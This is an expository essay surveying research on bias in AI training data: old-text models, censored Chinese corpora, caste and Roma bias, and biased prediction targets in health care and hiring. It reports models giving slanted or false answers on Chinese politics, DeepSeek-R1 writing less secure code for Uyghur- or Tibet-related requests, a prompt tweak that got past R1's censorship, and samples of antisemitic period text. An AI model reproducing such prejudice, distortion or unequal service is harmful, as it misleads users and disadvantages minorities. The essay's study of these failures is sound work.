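A link between "engineer" and men was accurate in 1910, but it becomes an error when a program trained on text from that year applies it to today's workforce. Even an up-to-date link can still cause harm. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and translation programs used to turn "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Even if these guesses were statistically more likely to be right, they were wrong about every female doctor and every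 male nurse, and the reader could not see that the program had guessed.

The share of women among engineers is even less useful in a program that scores job applicants, because it hardly helps predict whether a particular female applicant is a good engineer.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems that text simply reflects reality. Garg and colleagues obtained ratings of how stereotypically male or female people considered various jobs. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embeddings, while the actual share of women in each job explained 41%. When the researchers put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. This may overstate the role of stereotypes, since the raters judged the same words that the embeddings represent, while the census categories had to be reduced to single words. The result is still evidence that the text reflects stereotypes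 as well as employment figures. The association between Asian surnames and "barbaric" is also a stereotype, since no statistic could make that description accurate.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as bias that does harm, and argue that it is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". On this view, no formula can separate harmful associations from harmless ones, because the numbers look alike. A historian can use the link between "engineer" and men to study the labour market of 1910, while the same link in a hiring program can keep somebody from getting a job. This seems logically right to me, and it means that the association test can find worrying associations but cannot show that they harmed anybody.

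### Language models trained only on old text

The sentences a language model writes show what it learned from a period's text more directly than embeddings do, since embeddings only place words near or far from each other. The ideal experiment would train two identical models, one on old text and one on new, and give both the same prompts.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

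The announcement compares the two models only on tests of ability, not on what they write about women or ethnic minorities. Comparing their writing about these groups would show the effect of the period on prejudice, though not perfectly, because a collection of books and patents differs from web pages in more than its date. Scanning errors also affect how well models learn. In the developers' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

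Göttlich and colleagues, at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, built a similar model called Ranke-4B. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another, TypewriterLM.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (a token is a word or part of one) | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
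| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

Ranke-4B may be the most useful model for isolating the effect of a period, because one team made versions with different cutoff dates. Apart from the period of their training texts, its 1913 and 1946 versions should have fewer differences than Talkie and a model trained on the web.

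Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1913 works poorly, although it would be much cheaper. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone gave convincing results. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers, such as saying that the writer was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old text helped, but human readers could still tell the results from real period writing.

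*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with models trained only on historical text, using English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. The historical models did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but the commercial models did much better when they had to write their own answers. None of the models was fully persuasive.

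### What the Polish models wrote

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) counted how often a historical model mentions ethnic groups. The developer collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and trained three models on them, for about $104 in computing costs. The models only continue text and do not follow instructions.

The cutoff seems to have kept later information out of the training data. When prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the largest model described a building that collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince. It also dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the EU as a union of royal houses.

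To see what the models write about groups unprompted, Kocur gave them neutral openings that named no national, ethnic or religious group, taken from documents kept out of the training data. A program searched the largest model's 2,577 continuations for words that refer to such groups and found at least one in 320 of them (12.42%). The figure for the middle-sized model was 12.77%.

Many of these continuations may be ordinary news that mentions a group without prejudice. Kocur therefore read 32 of the 320, in random order and using a written definition, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. That is about 9%, but with so few examples the true share could plausibly be anything from 3% to 24%. If so, between 0.4% and 3% of all the continuations expressed prejudice against a group they named. This is a rough estimate from one person's reading, and it leaves out any prejudice that the word search missed.

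Kocur also gave five current language models the same definition and asked them to classify 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word search had found. The models labelled between 6.3% and 39.9% of the continuations as prejudiced. Anyone who had used only one of these models could have reported a precise figure that depended mostly on which model they picked.

Kocur compared the Polish models with two modern ones on vocabulary and spelling, but not on prejudice. The 12.42% figure therefore can't show whether models trained on old text mention ethnic groups more often, or describe them more negatively, than modern models do.

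The models readily produced prejudiced text in response to leading prompts. Kocur prompted them with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a typical newspaper heading of the time about a province of Austria-Hungary. The middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness and was unfit for public office, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. The largest model wrote in the style of a population report and made up the numbers, giving the province 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 Jews in total. The second answer may mislead more people because it looks factual.

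Kocur did not try to remove such content, because historians need a model that reproduces the language of its sources. But Kocur recommends against letting the public chat with the models unless the operator adds a filter and clearly explains what the models are.

### Whose past the models represent

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that these models represent surviving texts rather than a person from the past. Which texts survive depends on who could write, what kinds of writing people published and what libraries kept. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, public discourse and a population.

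In the Galician example, the claim about texts is that a model trained on Polish newspapers produces the tavern-keeper stereotype. The claim about discourse is that the stereotype was common in the Polish press. The model's output can suggest this, and a historian can check it in the newspapers. The claim about the population is that most Poles believed the stereotype. The model provides very little evidence for this, since many people in Galicia could not read or write.

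The collection is narrow in other ways too. Almost four-fifths of the text came from the digital library of a single university, in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents were issues of periodicals. Kocur selected texts in Polish, so whatever Galician Jews published in Yiddish is missing, and the models learned about Galician Jews mainly from other people's descriptions. TypewriterLM is similarly limited, since 97.7% of its text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Broadstreet's article *History LLMs* warns that such models risk reproducing colonial hierarchies because of these limitations.

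Later text also gets into the training data, for example through modern introductions to old books or wrong dates in a catalogue. Talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training text should end in 1930. Luo and colleagues mention a model of nineteenth-century London that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish text is from after 1918. Leaks of this size can invalidate a test of whether a model could have predicted the future, but they probably have little effect on how the model describes women or minorities.

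Post-training may alter those descriptions much more. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. Then they had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers, and trained it to get higher ratings. They also trained it on conversations with another version of Claude. They acknowledge that this affects its behaviour, and report that a smaller version ended up writing in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Claude rated how well the answers followed instructions, not their moral views, but as a modern model it might still have rated politer answers higher. If the chatbot seems less prejudiced than its sources, Claude's influence could be the reason.

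Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this with TypewriterLM. In their post-training examples, each answer may contain only words from a passage published before 1914, plus common function words such as "the". This reduces modern influence but does not remove it, because a current model wrote many of the questions and current models helped to select the examples.

People draw conclusions about the past from what such a chatbot tells them. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 participants talk to either Talkie or a current OpenAI model and predict its moral judgements. People tend to believe that past generations were more moral than the present one, and talking to Talkie weakened this belief more than talking to the current model did. The researchers caution that the experiment does not establish what people in 1930 believed. They also say that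 other differences between the two chatbots could explain part of the effect, because no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

### Reading today's insults into old words

Current models can make the reverse mistake and find an insult in an old text where the writer meant none. A "nutter" was once someone who gathered or sold nuts, and "pansy" in a newspaper of 1880 probably refers to a flower.

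Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a list of 19 English words that have both neutral and derogatory senses. They started with more than 20,000 candidates from lists of offensive words and checked them against about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 and a similar number of recent online posts. They say current models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive, because most of their training text is recent and their post-training teaches them to be wary of such words. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not measure how often it happens.

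The researchers did design their method around the problem. In one step, they showed a model only a word's dictionary definitions, not the word itself, so that it could not rely on the word's modern associations. In another, they asked two versions of Google's Gemini to judge the words first as a linguist of the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. Repeated runs of the same version agreed on only about 20% of the words they selected, so the researchers combined ten runs of each version.

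To check the process, they also followed five known cases through it, including "snowflake", and all five survived. But the instructions for the historical linguist gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive, so its survival is weak evidence that the process works.

The list is more useful as a set of test cases than as a guide to old texts. All 19 words on it moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers seldom printed insults. But "swine" and "wench" were insults long before 1900. An archive that treated old uses as innocent would overlook real insults instead of flagging harmless words, so a person has to check how each sentence uses the word.

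Hoeken (2026), in *Prompting Across Time*, tested how well large language models detect offensive language from the past and the present, and found that smaller models trained specifically for the task still did better.

### Old books in new models

Few people will ever use a model of nineteenth-century Polish, but old text also goes into general-purpose models. Developers have a legal reason to use it, because books published in the United States before 1931 are out of copyright there, while the use of newer books has led to lawsuits. In 2025 Harvard's library released the text of nearly a million old volumes for training AI, a collection that also supplied most of TypewriterLM's text. The Common Pile, also released in 2025, combines out-of-copyright books with other freely usable text, and its makers trained two general-purpose models on it.

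Developers can filter the worst passages out of old books, but doing so removes some of the historical record. It is unclear how much prejudice the unfiltered books add to a general model. They usually make up a small part of its training data, which will contain far more modern text about women or Jews. The effect is probably greatest for peoples whom modern writers rarely mention, because much of what the model learns about them may come from a colonial official's account.

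## Data shaped by state control and social hierarchy

Little text by poor or colonised people survives from 1900, partly because few of them could publish. Today almost anyone can publish online, but some governments still decide which accounts remain.

Suppose 1,000 web pages describe a protest, 600 of them critical of the police and 400 supportive. Censors delete 500 of the critical pages, and state newspapers publish 900 more supportive ones. The critical share falls from 60% to about 7% (100 of 1,400). A language model trained on these 1,400 pages will by default describe the protest as the supportive pages do.

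Censorship also discourages people from writing. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites research which found that after an earlier block in 2005, even editors outside the blocked area contributed less, apparently because they had lost readers.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its size makes it attractive to developers who need Chinese text. Its editors must register their real names, and reviewers check every edit before it appears. Articles on national leaders and other sensitive subjects may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement"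 of 1989, the site returned an error.

Another team had already used the same algorithm to train separate word embeddings on Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts adapted the association test of Caliskan and colleagues to see whether words for a topic lay closer to positive or negative words. One list of positive and negative words followed party propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other contained general words of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

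| Topic | Effect size, propaganda words | Effect size, general words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

The results for democracy, social control and the party agree on both lists, while those for freedom and collective action depend on the list. The results for dissidents are unusual, and Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about them for their embeddings to mean much. Although Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to two-thirds of the 18 dissidents. Censorship can therefore leave a model with a weak representation of a person rather than a hostile one.

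To test whether the difference matters in use, Yang and Roberts trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. The best pair had almost equal accuracy on political headlines (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia), but the two tended to make different errors. Programs using Baidu Baike rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. One rated a headline as negative in which Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could have democracy like Taiwan's, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human labellers rated it positive. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures would probably have chosen Baidu Baike.

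The embeddings must have caused this difference, since everything else was the same. It is less certain that censorship made the embeddings differ, because the two encyclopedias also have different editors and subjects, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship.

### State media in the training text of language models

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for copies of Chinese state media articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*,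 a program split every document into five-word sequences and measured how closely these matched the sequences in the state articles.

It matched 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

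Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, entered the first ten words, and checked whether the model supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model. Their training data probably included the phrases they completed.

Waight and colleagues also gave copies of Llama 2, an open Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, additional training on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's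 answer to "Is China an autocracy?" described China as a democratic country. The answers from the original model and the one trained on web pages both described it as an autocracy.

This experiment is the study's best evidence, because the comparison with other state news rules out the explanation that any Chinese reporting on the same events would have the same effect. But text added at the end of training may well affect a model more than the same text mixed in from the start, and Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles what companies do.

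Among the other languages tested, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese had the largest effect on answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and a somewhat smaller effect on answers in Korean. These languages share some written symbols with simplified Chinese.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China's politics, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other matters. Waight and colleagues then examined 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to praise the government more in the local language than in English. That is only a correlation, but it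 suggests the problem extends beyond China.

### Evidence on ethnic and religious minorities

The two studies above concern political topics, and a model that describes a ruling party favourably does not discriminate against anyone by doing so. If state media supply most of the text about a persecuted minority, a model will probably repeat the state's view of that minority too, but neither study tested this.

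In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and classed 23 of the questions as ethnic issues. These include the mass detentions in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, and the demolition of a Tibetan Buddhist monastic complex. BaiChuan, the Chinese model that refused most often, declined 60% of the questions. It refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by those about ethnic issues. Such refusals hide what happened to Uyghurs and Tibetans, but they do not show that the model describes either group badly.

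*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, found signs of worse service for these groups. Researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write computer code and varied only whom the code was for. When the request didn't specify this, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

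If this result holds up, it matters more than a slanted answer about history, because a Uyghur organisation could lose its members' data without asking a political question. However, the Tibet figure comes from 250 programs and is one of 121 combinations tested, so chance may have exaggerated it. Another model rated the security of the code, though its ratings matched a human's on 91% of a small sample. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone trained R1 to write bad code for Uyghurs. It suggests that training on party-approved answers led the model to associate these names with bad things in general.

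Minorities also lose out when developers neglect their languages. Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, compared six Chinese and four Western models. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin but no better at minority languages, although Chinese companies presumably have better access than American ones to text in Uyghur, Kazakh and Tibetan. Most of the models could not identify Uyghur, and none was good at identifying Kazakh. Wang and colleagues point to China's policy of promoting Mandarin and to developers' wish to do well on English-language tests. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

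Chinese-language models also reproduce ordinary stereotypes. Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024), in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 social groups in China from a search engine and two language models. Many of the stereotypes they found in the models were potentially offensive. These could come from users' posts as easily as from state media.

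### Three causes of the same answer

If a chatbot says nothing about the detentions in Xinjiang, its training data may have lacked the facts, post-training may have taught it to avoid them, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes these as three layers of control. Chinese companies filter their training text for forbidden keywords. The regulator also reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

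| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Censored training data | Change the training text and retrain | The answers change with the text |
| Rules added in post-training | Compare versions of a model before and after post-training | Only the later version avoids the topic |
| Filter on the finished product | Download the model and run it without the company's service | The missing answer appears |

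CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, so no product filter could have caused its refusals. The model sometimes planned a complete answer for Falun Gong in its visible reasoning and then declined to give it. *R1dacted* (2025) analyses more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and reports that a simple change to the prompt largely got around the censorship. Because R1 could answer many of these prompts, gaps in its training data are unlikely to fully explain its refusals.

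*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained the base model (the model before post-training) to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless prompts. Afterwards, the two still differed sharply on topics sensitive in China but matched on most others. Two versions of Llama 2, an American model, showed no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's different behaviour on these topics arose in post-training, though not that anyone intended it.

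Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for the missing facts inside finished models. Frank measured how a model's internal activity differed between sensitive questions and similar harmless ones, then removed that difference while the model answered. Three of the four models then gave accurate answers, so they had learned the facts, but post-training had kept them from using that knowledge. The fourth replaced the real events with wrong ones.

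Frank also used matched questions, such as one about Xinjiang and one about the American internment of people of Japanese descent. In one family of models, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, which would look like an improvement in a test that counted only refusals. Over the same generations, the answers' scores for slant towards the party's view rose to the maximum. Another AI model assigned the slant scores, and such judges often disagree with people.

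Outsiders who cannot download a model have weaker tests. Pan and Xu reasoned that if censored Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept the request the same and changed only the country. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China, and also resisted helping to organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. General caution does not explain the difference between countries, but the test cannot distinguish the effects of post-training from those of a filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell the two apart in a closed model.

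Even a refusal may not show whether a model is withholding information or lacks it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when asked about political figures. But its refusal count for all the models tested includes some claims to have no information about the person, which might be true if the training text left that person out.

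Post-training seems to be the main cause of refusals in the Chinese models whose internals researchers have been able to examine. Training data better explains why American models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese, since their developers had no obvious reason to train them to do so.

### Caste in India

A social hierarchy can skew text even without censorship. Caste divides people in South Asia into ranked groups by birth. Brahmins, traditionally priests, are at the top, and Dalits, whom other castes treated as "untouchable", are at the bottom. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, but discrimination continues. Surnames often reveal caste, so they can serve as a proxy for it.

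Bias tests built in the United States usually leave out caste. BBQ, a widely used set of questions that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, covers nine categories, including race, religion and age, but not caste. A model can therefore score well on BBQ and still discriminate against Dalits.

In 2023 Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues at Oxford published Indian-BhED, a set of sentences that a model can complete with either a stereotype or its opposite, for example by choosing between "Brahmin" and "Dalit". Most of the models they tested were biased towards the stereotype, more strongly than on American sentences about race and gender. This comparison is rough because the two sets of sentences differ in more than country.

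In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the caste sentences, which have a blank for the model to fill, as in "The sewage cleaner is ___". GPT-5 chose the stereotype in 80 of 105 cases (76%), compared with about half expected from a model with no preference. The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never refused. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

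The magazine also tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator. For "a Brahmin job" it showed light-skinned priests, and for "a Dalit job" it showed dark-skinned men with brooms or rubbish. For "a Dalit behavior", three of the first ten images showed animals, and four of the next ten showed Dalmatians. People have long insulted Dalits by comparing them to animals. Sora may have reproduced that insult or confused "Dalit" with "Dalmatian", and the images alone aren't enough to tell which.

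Other tests are closer to ordinary use. In 2024 Preetam Dammu and colleagues at the University of Washington had eight models write 1,920 conversations between colleagues about a job applicant, varying the applicant's race or caste. They found harmful content in 69% of the conversations about caste, compared with 48% of all conversations. In 2025 Agrima Seth and colleagues published an analysis of more than 7,200 stories GPT-4 Turbo wrote about events such as Indian weddings. Dominant castes and Hindus appeared far more often than their share of the population would suggest, even when the prompt encouraged diversity.

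Translating an American test does not solve the problem, because the stereotypes differ too. BharatBBQ, released by Aditya Tomar and colleagues in 2025, adapts BBQ to Indian society and covers eight languages. Models were often more biased in Indian languages than in English. IndiCASA, another Indian test from 2025, found less bias about religion than about other traits, and its creators suggest that worldwide efforts to reduce religious bias may explain this. If they are right, models have improved most on the kinds of prejudice that developers already measure.

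### Roma in Europe

Roma are Europe's largest ethnic minority, with an estimated 10 to 12 million people. There seem to be far fewer published tests of how language models treat Roma than of how they treat caste, but some of the records a model could learn from are well known.

In 2013 the newspaper Dagens Nyheter revealed that police in southern Sweden kept a register, arranged by family, of more than 4,000 people, mostly Roma, including about 1,000 children. Swedish courts later found that the state had discriminated against people by registering them because of their ethnicity. There is no evidence that anyone used the register to train a model to predict crime, but such a model would learn to associate having Roma relatives with crime.

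A Dutch police project shows that such assumptions can also enter a system without any training. In Roermond, cameras recorded passing cars, and software scored how likely the occupants were to be pickpockets or shoplifters. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the project targeted people from Eastern Europe, particularly Roma, partly by using the country on a car's number plate. Police wrote this profile themselves, so better training data would not have corrected it.

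### Whether any text is neutral

Critics of efforts to remove bias object that all text reflects some culture, so removing one society's assumptions may only replace them with another's. Yang and Roberts raise this problem themselves, asking what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like. They use Chinese Wikipedia as the closest equivalent to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but its editors have their own views too. Ball and Hackemann also concede that people from different societies will disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

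In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal asked six models to classify how elites held power in five countries between 1600 and 2000. The Chinese models tended to answer "force", while the American ones leaned towards wealth and control of opinion. Neither answer is simply wrong, so replacing Chinese text with American text would exchange one interpretation for another. But the study is weak evidence of a national difference, because each model answered only once and one of the three models counted as American was a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

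The objection has much less force against plain falsehoods, which are untrue from any culture's point of view. One Chinese model tested by Pan and Xu identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 disputed events, including the suppression of minorities, by comparing each answer with a factual account and a distorted one. With neutral prompts, between 11% and 32% of the answers, depending on the model, were no closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. When the prompt asked for the distorted version, this rose to between 81% and 97%. The test still depends on a judgement about which account is factual, which Ortu and colleagues made from scholarly sources without historians' direct involvement.

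Another problem with the objection is that members of a society disagree. Many Dalits, who are as Indian as Brahmins, have spent their lives opposing the idea that caste determines what a person is fit for. A model that repeats this idea favours one side of a dispute within India. India's constitution forbids caste discrimination, so correcting the model does not require American values.

Yang and Roberts suggest a more modest standard than neutrality, which is that nobody has excluded certain ideas from the collection of text in advance. They admit that it is hard to tell afterwards what is missing. Members of groups such as Uyghurs, Dalits and Roma are best placed to notice what is missing from text about them, so developers would need to ask them before training.

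## Past decisions used as training targets

Much of what hospitals, employers and welfare offices record about people is the institutions' own behaviour, such as how much they spent on a patient, whom they hired or whom they investigated. If a developer uses one of these records as the label, the model learns to predict what the institution will do. Such a model can be very accurate and still disadvantage a group that the institution has treated badly.

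Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing to its sickest patients and picks them by predicted spending. In the past it spent $1,000 a year per unit of illness in group A but only $800 in group B, perhaps because people in B live farther away and miss more appointments. A model predicts next year's spending perfectly, and the hospital admits everyone with a prediction of at least $8,000. Patients in group A qualify at illness level 8 (8 × $1,000), but patients in group B qualify only at level 10 (10 × $800). A woman in group B at level 9 is sicker than some group A patients who qualify, but her predicted spending is $7,200, so the hospital turns her away.

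Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because every prediction is right. More records would not help either, since they would contain the same gap in spending.

### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial product that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

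The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and to data on the patients' later health. Their sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. For each patient, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex, but not race, to predict total medical spending. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

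The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

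This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, Black patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes towards Black patients. The gap wasn't visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker.

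To estimate how much a repair would change, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at that cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the unfairness, but no hospital could use this swap to select patients without taking race into account.

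The other figure comes from an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs and method, changing only the target.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
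| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Because the models differed only in what they predicted, this is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity. However, the patients selected by predicted illness accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money.

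Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

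### What became of tools like it

The product was Impact Pro, made by the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. New York's regulators told the company in a 2019 letter to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information and the doctor's expertise. That defence is weak, given the enrolment figures. It is unclear whether Optum ever put the corrected target into the version that hospitals use.

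The practice continued after the scandal. In 2020 an investigation by the health news site STAT, quoted on Slashdot, found similar problems in several other algorithms. In January 2024, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* described how outreach programmes for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, typically chose patients using models trained to predict high costs.

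A federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, now forbids the health-care providers it covers from discriminating through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and some other traits. This second duty concerns inputs, but the fault in Optum's algorithm was in its target. The algorithm left out race, so the duty would have applied to it only because it used age and sex.

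Better targets also have problems. Hospitals count illnesses mostly from diagnoses, and people with fewer doctor visits receive fewer diagnoses. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) warns that underdiagnosis in ethnic minorities makes their predicted spending too low and probably makes estimates of disparities too small. The sickest patients may also not benefit most from extra care. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026), choosing Medicaid patients by how much they were likely to benefit led to meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits than choosing them by risk. New diagnoses, refused insurance claims and new social needs were more common among the patients chosen by likely benefit.

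A developer can at least compare targets before building a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for doing this, and reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence for the best-known example from hiring is much weaker. It comes from one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on interviews with five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

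According to them, Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

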